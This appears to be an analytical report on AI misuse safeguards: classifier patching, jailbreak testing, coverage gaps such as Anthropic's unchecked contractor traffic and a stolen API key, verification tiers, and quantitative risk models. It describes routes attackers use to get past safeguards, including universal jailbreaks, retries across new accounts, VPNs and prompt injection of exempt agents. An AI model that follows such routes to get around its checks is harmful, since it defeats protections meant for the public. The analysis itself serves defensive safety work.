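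To tell these cases apart, testers have to attack the patched system again and measure how long they take to break it. The institute's work on GPT-5.6 comes closest to such a test. OpenAI's fixes may have made each round harder, but the institute still succeeded in every round before the launch. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

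Patches are still useful, because an attacker who has spent days on a jailbreak loses that work when the developer blocks it, but the developer has to learn about the jailbreak quickly. Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Criminals won't report the jailbreaks they find, so Anthropic also depends on monitoring conversations afterwards, including through Claude's self-assessment. None of this works for open-weight models, since the developer can't change a copy that someone else is running.

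The institute argues that safeguards can be worthwhile even if they eventually fail. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so after a while many people will have that ability without any safeguards. Until then, defenders can use the strongest models to fix flaws and prepare. By this standard, a regularly patched classifier only has to keep most attackers out until the ability is commonplace, which is much easier than keeping everyone out for good.

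A developer that releases a patch for every minor jailbreak will also gradually make its model less useful if each patch flags a few more harmless requests, as the June patch did. These false positives add up until the developer trains a better classifier.

### Who tested which version

The institute has no product to sell, which makes its results the most independent available. But it depends on developers for early access, and the version it attacks may differ from the one the public gets. It also attacks the whole system, including the model's own refusals, so the times it reports don't measure the classifier alone. Anthropic and OpenAI can test each part separately and know which version they are testing, but they decide what to test and what to publish.

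All test results go out of date when the developer changes the safeguard. Fable 5's bounty tested the pre-launch classifiers. Anthropic has since added the June patch, rewritten the biology rules and released two new versions of Fable. The bounty result is therefore weak evidence about Fable 5.2, which blocks far fewer requests and runs on a different model.

Anthropic gave no attack times or success rates with its assurance about Fable 5.2's robustness. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before its release, according to Help Net Security, but a test of the model alone can't show how well Fable's classifiers withstand an attack.

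The one published figure that reflects real attackers concerns distillation, which Anthropic says happens on an industrial scale. It earlier reported that the techniques now used in Fable 5.2 reduced the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. The distillers had a commercial reason to keep trying and weren't volunteers in a test, so the result is valuable even though it comes from Anthropic and covers several protections together. The range is wide, however. To make up for the loss by sending more requests, distillers would need ten times as many at a 90% reduction and a hundred times as many at 99%.

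## Which traffic is checked and who is exempted

A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it, so an attacker whose requests take another route doesn't need a jailbreak. Let c be the share of harmful requests that reach the classifier and r the share of those that it flags. The safeguard then catches this share of all harmful requests:

c × r

A classifier that checks 99% of harmful requests and flags 99% of those it checks catches about 98% overall. It misses about twice as many as it would if it checked them all. A gap in coverage lets many more harmful requests through once attackers know about it. If half of all harmful requests go through an unchecked route, the same classifier misses 50.5% of them, and a perfect one would still miss 50%.

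### The contractor case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the clearest example of unchecked traffic. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not check any traffic on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

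The contractors' traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have marked as suspicious, so no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer. Anthropic noticed only in April 2026, according to the Russian technology writer Darth Sahara (2026), in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*.

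Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, for instance as a red teamer.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything people had typed on the platforms in those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and 62 from other use. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of possibly dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

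The review is less reassuring about the red-teaming transcripts. A malicious person hired as a red teamer could have explained dangerous questions as part of the job. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378 flagged ones, then even if about 35 of the 378 were real misuse, there was a 5% chance of finding none.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It reasons that serious help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, enough to spread a project over many short conversations. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also objects that someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer.

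The company published its previous risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It rated the risk as "very low" then and now says it was "low". It also thinks other undiscovered faults of this kind are more likely than it had believed. The blogger thezvi concludes that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had avoided them altogether.

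The classifiers were missing until April, but counting flags could have exposed the problem much earlier. In Anthropic's trial of its newer cascade, the system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,000 flags, but the platforms recorded none. A developer can also regularly test every route with requests that should trigger a flag, which would reveal a missing classifier within days. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a related measure, new controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

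### A stolen key

In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic to another problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model, and were using models outside their assigned work. Their access lasted several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then withholding from the public. Again, no biology classifier was running.

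The Next Web reports that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The company's own monitoring had not flagged the access. Nobody took the model's weights or customer data. thezvi thinks distillation was a much more likely use of the key than weapons research.

### What the text can't settle

Developers also exempt some traffic on purpose, because a hospital laboratory and an attacker may send the same request. A classifier that reads only the text gives both the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

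In a 2026 case, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such work can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026), Anthropic became suspicious partly because the work would take place at a military research institute, although the application suggested that the researchers were civilians. Leaving the institute out of the request would have removed that evidence without changing the science.

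Identity and authorisation can supply some of the missing information. Let a be the share of honest senders who pass an identity check, and b the share of malicious ones. Among people who pass, the odds that a sender is malicious become:

odds before × b / a

Suppose 100,000 people send the same request and 100 of them are malicious. If half of the honest senders and 2% of the malicious ones pass verification, the verified group has 49,950 honest people and 2 malicious ones, so about 1 in 25,000 is malicious. Among unverified senders, the share is about 1 in 500. With the threshold of 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, from the earlier example of the cost rule, the developer should answer the request for verified senders and flag it for the others.

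The check is useful only if b is much smaller than a. That may be true of lone criminals, but a state weapons programme can employ real scientists at a real institute. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. For those programmes' staff, b could be as high as a, in which case the check would add nothing.

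Knowing who someone is may also not reveal their purpose. Anthropic identified about 35 potentially concerning biological research efforts in 30 days of activity. It described the people in its case studies as working scientists but could not be certain whether they intended harm, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

Whether security testing is legitimate depends on the system owner's permission as well as the tester's identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come before a repair or a break-in. A professional who tests a client's network legally would break the law by running the same tests on a stranger's. An AI developer can verify the tester's identity once, but it can't easily check who owns every system the tester later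 examines.

### OpenAI's levels of access

OpenAI launched the Trusted Access for Cyber pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. People who identified themselves could do security work that the model's safeguards might otherwise interrupt. Members still couldn't use the model to steal data, create or spread malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invite-only programme.

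The scheme is now part of Daybreak, which has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that a fix works. Organisations and individuals can apply. An individual must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development. It accepts only organisations, with a few exceptions, and gives them models specialised for security work. Access to the strongest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

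The looser safeguards are off by default, so a member has to turn them on for a request or a project. OpenAI forbids members from reselling their access or building it into products for customers. Some safeguards remain even for Red members, and neither level automatically exempts a customer from data retention.

Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI suggests that members who want fewer refusals than they get on Astra switch to a supported model, which means doing by hand what a fallback does automatically. OpenAI says it is working on extending the exemption to Astra, but for now Blue, the level open to the most people, doesn't cover the company's strongest models.

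### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began in April 2026 with one level of access for Opus models. It has had three tiers since October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes them as follows.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
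| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

No tier allows extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage or the mass destruction of data. The biology safeguards also stay in place after approval, so a security tester can't use approval to get help with a biological virus.

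All three tiers include Mythos, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders in April. An independent researcher can now apply with a passport and possibly a selfie, and may have a decision within two days. The classifiers still enforce the limits of the researcher's tier, but b in the formula above is probably higher than when only a handful of chosen companies had access.

Red Team applicants must provide more evidence. A testing firm can point to an accreditation or a vulnerability it recently discovered, while a company's internal team can submit a test report with confidential details removed. Internal teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic relies on this promise and doesn't check each test itself.

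Biologists waited longer for their own scheme. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August, it had no general route for professional researchers. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives them Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. After Fable 5.1 came out in September, the vendor IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only. Researchers could apply by the time Mythos 5.2 came out in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

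OpenAI's equivalent is for selected institutions that have service agreements with it. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and how they intend to use the models. For the institutions it approves, the models answer questions on dual-use subjects in more detail but still block some content. A small laboratory without such an agreement remains subject to the standard safeguards, which OpenAI acknowledges can cause "high friction" for legitimate researchers.

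### Monitoring the people who are exempt

A developer that loosens a classifier for someone relies more on finding misuse afterwards. Anthropic therefore requires members of the cyber programme to let it keep their data. By default, people may also review conversations that an automated system has flagged. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support that review, so most Bedrock customers can't join the programme.

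Retention also helps catch attackers who steal accounts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that attackers have used stolen accounts or API keys against the customers who owned them, and that Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. The review of contractor transcripts also depended on retention, because there were no classifier records.

Some organisations are exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos, and they can keep that exemption when they join the cyber programme for internal work. Their employees then work under looser classifiers, and Anthropic has no stored conversations to search if something goes wrong. Anthropic may choose these customers carefully, but someone who broke into one of their accounts would benefit from both exemptions. Anthropic is developing an alternative that would let eligible organisations store the data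 in cloud systems they control.

An exempt agent is also at risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an agent follows them. An attacker might use this to make the agent do biological work. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that an attacker would get serious help this way. It argues that if hijacking agents on a large scale were practical, people would already be doing it to get free computing, and no large operation of that kind seems to have succeeded. This is evidence against mass hijacking, but someone planning a weapon might need to hijack only one agent with the right exemption.

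### More members, more stolen accounts

Suppose each exempt account has a 0.1% chance per year of being taken over by an attacker. With 100 accounts, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one is taken over in a given year. With 5,000 accounts, the chance is 99.3%, and the developer should expect about five takeovers a year. A scheme this large can't rely on every account staying secure, so it has to limit what an attacker can do with one.

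OpenAI's physical keys make stolen passwords much less useful, since a thief also needs the physical key. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace API keys at least every seven days, so an API key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average. It plans to ban long-lived API keys for these members from 15 December 2026. Red Team members need stronger protections, including background checks and devices that their organisation controls. The organisations attest to these measures themselves, so the protection partly depends on their honesty and competence.

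Account sharing is harder to prevent because the person who shares an account has already passed the checks. Anthropic counts the users in its two higher tiers, and an organisation that exceeds the user limit in its developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. On Team plans, however, Defense Access applies to every user, including people who never do security work.

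Security companies raise a similar problem because their customers have not been vetted. Anthropic will consider a service in which the company's staff use Claude and customers receive only the finished work. It also accepts some defensive products whose users can't direct the model. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts, because an unvetted customer could use the company's exemption.

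### The work of vetting

Anthropic warns that Red Team reviews already take longer than the two-week target because of high demand. The workload depends mostly on the number of organisations. Covering 10,000 testers would take 134 reviews if they worked in teams of 75, but 2,000 if they worked in firms of five. Smaller firms therefore take more work to vet per person, and they are less likely to have a well-known accreditation.

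The tiers reduce this work as a cascade reduces computation. A quick check handles the many people who want help with defence, and a slower one handles the few who want help attacking power grids. In both systems, the quick check has to be good enough for what it lets through. If Mythos's successors are more dangerous, Anthropic may have to move some defensive tasks to a higher tier, and thousands of members might then need the slower review.

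### Access across borders

Users can also hide their location. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases got around controls that block Claude in certain regions. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that after Claude refused the chikungunya request, the user tried to reach less restricted models through a VPN, a service that conceals where a connection comes from. Anthropic banned some accounts in these cases and limited suspicious ones to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5.

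None of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos, so they aren't evidence that anyone has deceived the newer verification programmes. Checking identity documents should make evasion harder than checking location alone. However, the developer then has to judge documents and company registers from many countries, and a fake research company may be easier to register in some than in others.

Governments may also restrict who qualifies. In June 2026, Anthropic had to suspend Fable and Mythos for everyone to comply with an order, because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. A programme that has already checked passports could comply with a similar order without suspending everyone. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a foreign power company may hesitate to describe its weaknesses in an application.

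### Whether exemptions help the right people

Complaints about blocks come from security professionals and from people doing fairly ordinary programming. Helton (April 2026) described being blocked after asking Claude Code about new options for Git hooks, small programs that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. AppSec Santa (2026) found that Claude Code wouldn't discuss a worm that targeted Claude Code itself. Both error messages pointed the user to the verification programme.

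Applying to an exemption scheme makes sense for someone whose work the classifiers flag every day, but a programmer who sees one false flag a month will probably just reword the question. Suppose security professionals receive 60% of all false flags, 70% of those flags go to professionals who join a scheme, and membership removes 80% of a member's false flags. The total then falls by 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about a third, but only members benefit. Anthropic warns that members may still encounter blocks on work their tier allows.

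Some professionals who wanted to join Anthropic's verification programme couldn't. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, developers of security software complained that Opus 4.8 had become almost unusable for them. Anthropic referred them to Cursor, where they found no way to apply. According to a reply in another thread, *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, Cursor offered the programme to Enterprise teams but not to individuals. Anthropic now accepts applications through outside platforms for its two lower tiers, though users still have to go through the platform first.

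Exemptions may also lead a developer to treat everyone else more strictly. A false positive does more harm to a security firm or a drug laboratory than to most users. Exempting those customers lowers the average harm from a false positive among the remaining users, so the cost rule supports a stricter threshold for the remaining users. That is reasonable for people who rarely ask about restricted subjects, but it is hard on students and self-taught researchers, who may ask about them often and have few credentials to show.

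## How reliable the gate must be as the guarded model grows more dangerous

How many misses a developer can accept depends on how many people are seriously trying to cause harm and how much the guarded model would help them. A simple estimate of the harm per year is:

H = A × q × u

Here A is the number of serious attempts a year, q is the chance that an attempt gets the strong model's full help, and u is the average harm that this help adds. With 20 attempts a year, a q of 5% and a u of 1 unit, H is 1. If a new model attracts twice as many attempts and its help adds ten times as much harm, H rises to 40 × 0.05 × 10 = 20. To bring H back to 1, the developer has to cut q twentyfold, from 5% to 0.25%.

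This formula adds up the misses over a year, whereas the cost rule for setting a threshold applies to one request at a time. The formula leaves out any harm from the fallback model's answers, which the developer has to count separately.

### Retries

The q in the formula isn't the classifier's miss rate, because a harmful project may need several answers and an attacker can ask for each one more than once. If the project needs k separate answers, the attacker gets n tries at each, and the classifier misses each try independently with probability m, then:

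q = (1 − (1 − m)ⁿ)ᵏ

How well a classifier protects a model depends heavily on how many tries an attacker gets. Suppose a project needs five answers and the classifier misses 20% of tries. With one try per answer, the attacker gets all five only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). With two tries per answer, the attacker has a 36% chance of getting any particular answer and a 0.6% chance of getting all five. With ten, those chances rise to 89% and 57%.

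The number of answers also determines how much the classifier must improve. The table shows the miss rate per try that the developer can allow if attackers get ten tries at each answer.

| Separate answers needed | Miss rate for q = 5% | Miss rate for q = 0.25% | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51% | 0.025% | 20 times |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.51% | 4.9 times |
| 5 | 7.7% | 3.5% | 2.2 times |

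Cutting q by a factor of 20 requires roughly halving the classifier's miss rate if a project needs five separate answers, but reducing the miss rate by the full factor of 20 if the project depends on a single answer.

### Bans, patches and shared jailbreaks

Account bans limit the number of tries. If the developer bans an account at its third flag, the attacker in the example has about a 0.5% chance of getting five answers past the classifier before the ban. But an attacker who opens a new account keeps the answers from the old one, and with ten accounts the chance of getting all five is 84%. Bans therefore add a lot of protection only if new accounts are hard to get.

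These calculations assume that tries are independent, and real ones usually aren't. If the attacker repeats the same wording and the classifier always classifies it the same way, ten tries are no better than one. A universal jailbreak helps the attacker, because a method that works for one answer works for all five. An attacker who tries ten different methods, each with a 20% chance of being universal, gets all five answers 89% of the time instead of 57%.

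Results from Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 lie between these extremes. The four people who got all eight questions answered each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Even after getting seven answers, they needed at least three more hours to get the last one. A method that worked on most questions still had to be adjusted for the next.

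Fast patching limits how long a shared attack method stays useful. Anthropic tested such patching on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red teaming. It had a language model write variations on the attacks in the first half, trained a classifier on them, and then tested the classifier on the attacks in the second half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. If tries were independent, an attacker who needed five answers and had ten tries at each would have had a 15% chance of getting all five before the patch and less than a one-in-a-million chance after it.

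That comparison overstates the patch's effectiveness, because both halves came from the same red-teaming programme and a new kind of attack might have little in common with either. The patch also raised the false-positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, but Anthropic warned that deploying it could take days. The company expected some attacks to need entirely new defences, which could take months.

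### An example safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model is capable enough and argues that the safeguards keep the risk tolerably low. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer needs a control case.

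*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer. The attacker it considers is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer must show that the expected harm from such people stays below a threshold T.

The argument starts by measuring red-team effort. Specialists write a set of requests that cover the steps toward the harm, and paid testers try to get them answered. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). Each tester's curve shows how many requests they got answered for the time they spent. Testers can start with the easiest requests and use jailbreaks they find online. A real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order, so the curves should underestimate the attacker's effort.

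The developer tests bans separately, since testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, a ban only adds hours to the tester's total. A second team works out how many hours to add by trying to get around the identity checks. Patching stays on during the main test and runs every 24 hours or after three answered requests, whichever comes first. This schedule assumes a novice can't make use of more than three answers a day.

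An uplift model then turns effort into risk. Let Q be the number of requests an attacker makes per day with an unguarded model, and E(r) the total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker makes the same requests as before but takes longer:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

p_pre(t) is an attacker's chance of success after time t with the unguarded model, and p_post(t) is the chance with the guarded one. For example, suppose an attacker who makes two requests a day has a 10% chance of success after 60 requests, or 30 days, with the unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 90 days, the attacker needs 120 days to have the same chance with the guarded model.

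The safeguards reduce risk because few people persist that long. Suppose half of all attackers would work for 30 days but only 5% would work for 120, and those who stop earlier achieve nothing. The average chance of success falls from 5% to 0.5%. The last step subtracts the risk that would exist without the model:

U = a × D × (P_post − P_none)

a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, and each P is an average chance of success. With ten attempts a year and a 0.1% chance of success without AI, the guarded model raises that chance by 0.4 percentage points, which adds 10 × 0.4% × D = 0.04D in expected damage a year. The unguarded model would add 0.49D, about 12 times as much. If the safeguard routes requests instead of blocking them, the developer would also have to include the fallback model's help in P_post.

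The developer keeps testing after release and promises to fix any problem within a month of a forecast that risk will exceed a threshold, T. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly removed all protection. In the simulation, risk took three months to exceed T because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on the settings they chose for their example. Both could become too optimistic as models improve. If a stronger model let someone finish a harmful project in a few days, a response within a month would come too late. They leave threats this fast as an open problem.

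They also describe the calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false. It treats attempts as independent, though one published jailbreak could help every attacker. It also fixes the number of attempts, though a more capable model might encourage more people to try. A developer can allow for such errors by choosing cautious numbers, but too much caution would produce false warnings and burden the developer needlessly. The method also works poorly when there are many routes to harm, because no set of test requests can cover them all. The method is therefore harder to apply to cybersecurity than to a specific biological weapon.

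### What developers have accepted as sufficient

Anthropic set a qualitative standard when it first introduced its stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in May 2025. It had to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain and use such a weapon, and put "significant obstacles" in their way. It didn't set a numerical limit, arguing that nobody could ground one in real-world statistics.

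The argument mainly concerned people who need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic considered a publicly known universal jailbreak the biggest danger to its safeguards and expected one to be available on at most 1 day in every 5 to 10. It thought attackers were less likely to find a jailbreak on their own, buy one, misuse a trusted customer's exemption or steal the model. It promised to act within 30 days if a change seriously weakened the argument, almost the same limit as in the example safety case.

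At a rate of 1 day in 5 to 10, a 60-day project would include 6 to 12 such days on average, and a patient attacker could save all the difficult questions for them, so this figure isn't a value of q. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might get a full plan quickly and carry it out without further help, but thought sustained advice would be much more useful. The claim that safeguards are sufficient depends heavily on that judgement.

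Anthropic also expected periods without working output classifiers to be rare and considered them worse than periods with a public jailbreak. The gap in coverage of its contractors, which began that same month, left one route without working output classifiers.

Anthropic's approach has since become more quantitative. In February 2026, a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, introduced regular Risk Reports that Anthropic (2026) says "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The August report assumes that AI makes little difference to a well-resourced group building a known chemical or biological weapon, but could help even such a group with a novel one. A safety case built around novices doesn't cover well-resourced groups seeking novel weapons.

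For novel weapons, thezvi relays three estimates from the report. Each threat actor has a 1–10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5–20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per actor. The overall range is ten times higher, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten threat actors.

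The highest estimate in that range is 400 times the lowest. A developer that wanted to keep the risk below 1 in 1,000 per decade would already meet that target if the lowest estimate were right, but would have to cut the risk by a factor of 20 if the highest were. The developer therefore can't use these estimates to work out how good its classifier has to be. The classifier also affects at most the first two steps, since it can't stop anyone from using a finished weapon.

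thezvi thinks several of the estimates are too low, especially the chance that someone uses a finished weapon or releases it by accident. He also objects that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. He nevertheless finds Anthropic's overall verdict on biological risk, "low, but not negligible", reasonable for now. Webull reports that Anthropic rated the risks from known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones.

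OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra affect several parts of the formula. Restricting specialised cyber models to approved customers reduces A, and suspending accounts reduces the number of tries. Astra's refusals reduce q, but its 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests doesn't measure q. If tries were independent, there would be a 59% chance that the model fails to refuse at least once in ten tries, but the attacker would still have to get past the separate classifiers. OpenAI also argues that a serious cyberattack needs help over many exchanges, which assumes that k is large.

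### Which inputs are measured

The number of attempts is hard to measure because developers can count only the misuse they detect. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes 35 potentially concerning biology projects from a 30-day period, which would come to about 430 a year if every month brought as many new ones. Because the intent of the researchers behind them is uncertain, anywhere from zero to hundreds could be real attempts.

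A is likely to rise with capability, at least in cybersecurity. According to Scripps News, the same report says that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". If that is right, people who previously lacked the skill to attempt such attacks will join those who already had it.

Developers can measure q more directly by having people attack the safeguards, but the result depends on who attacks. In thezvi's reading of the August report, the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A developer that relied only on its own bounty programme would therefore have underestimated q.

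The added harm u combines how much the model improves an attacker's chance of success with the damage that success would cause. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should measure the improvement in studies that compare what people can do with a frontier model and with conventional tools. Such studies can test individual steps, but nobody can run an experiment on a whole attack. Estimating the damage remains a matter of judgement. Anthropic expects that a novel pathogen could cause at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19.

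These studies also go out of date quickly. The August report cites one that found a 1.42-fold uplift, but that study tested models from 2025. thezvi doesn't find a speed-up of that size worrying. He is more concerned about a tenfold speed-up, or about a model that lets people do something they couldn't do before. In that second case, a modest average could hide a large gain for the few people stuck on one step.

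A successful jailbreak may also give less help than the unguarded model. In the 2025 demonstration, jailbroken answers contained about 69% as much of the graded detail as unguarded ones, on average across the eight questions. Participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so a determined attacker might have got more detail. Developers shouldn't count on this loss of quality to keep u low for later models, since the jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to leave its hacking skills intact.

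The choice of baseline also affects u. In 2025, Anthropic measured the harm from AI against the tools that attackers had in 2023. With that fixed baseline, u keeps rising as models improve. Anthropic applies a moving baseline to Log4Shell, which allows u to fall for older abilities. Two developers with identical classifiers could therefore disagree about whether the classifiers were good enough because they used different baselines.

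u and k probably change faster with capability than the other inputs. A weaker model may have to explain five steps in five separate answers, while a stronger one may plan and carry out all five after a single request. If the classifier missed 20% of harmful requests and judged only that single request, q with one try would rise from 0.03% to 20%. Classifiers that also check each step of an agent's work get more chances to stop it, but only if at least one step looks harmful.
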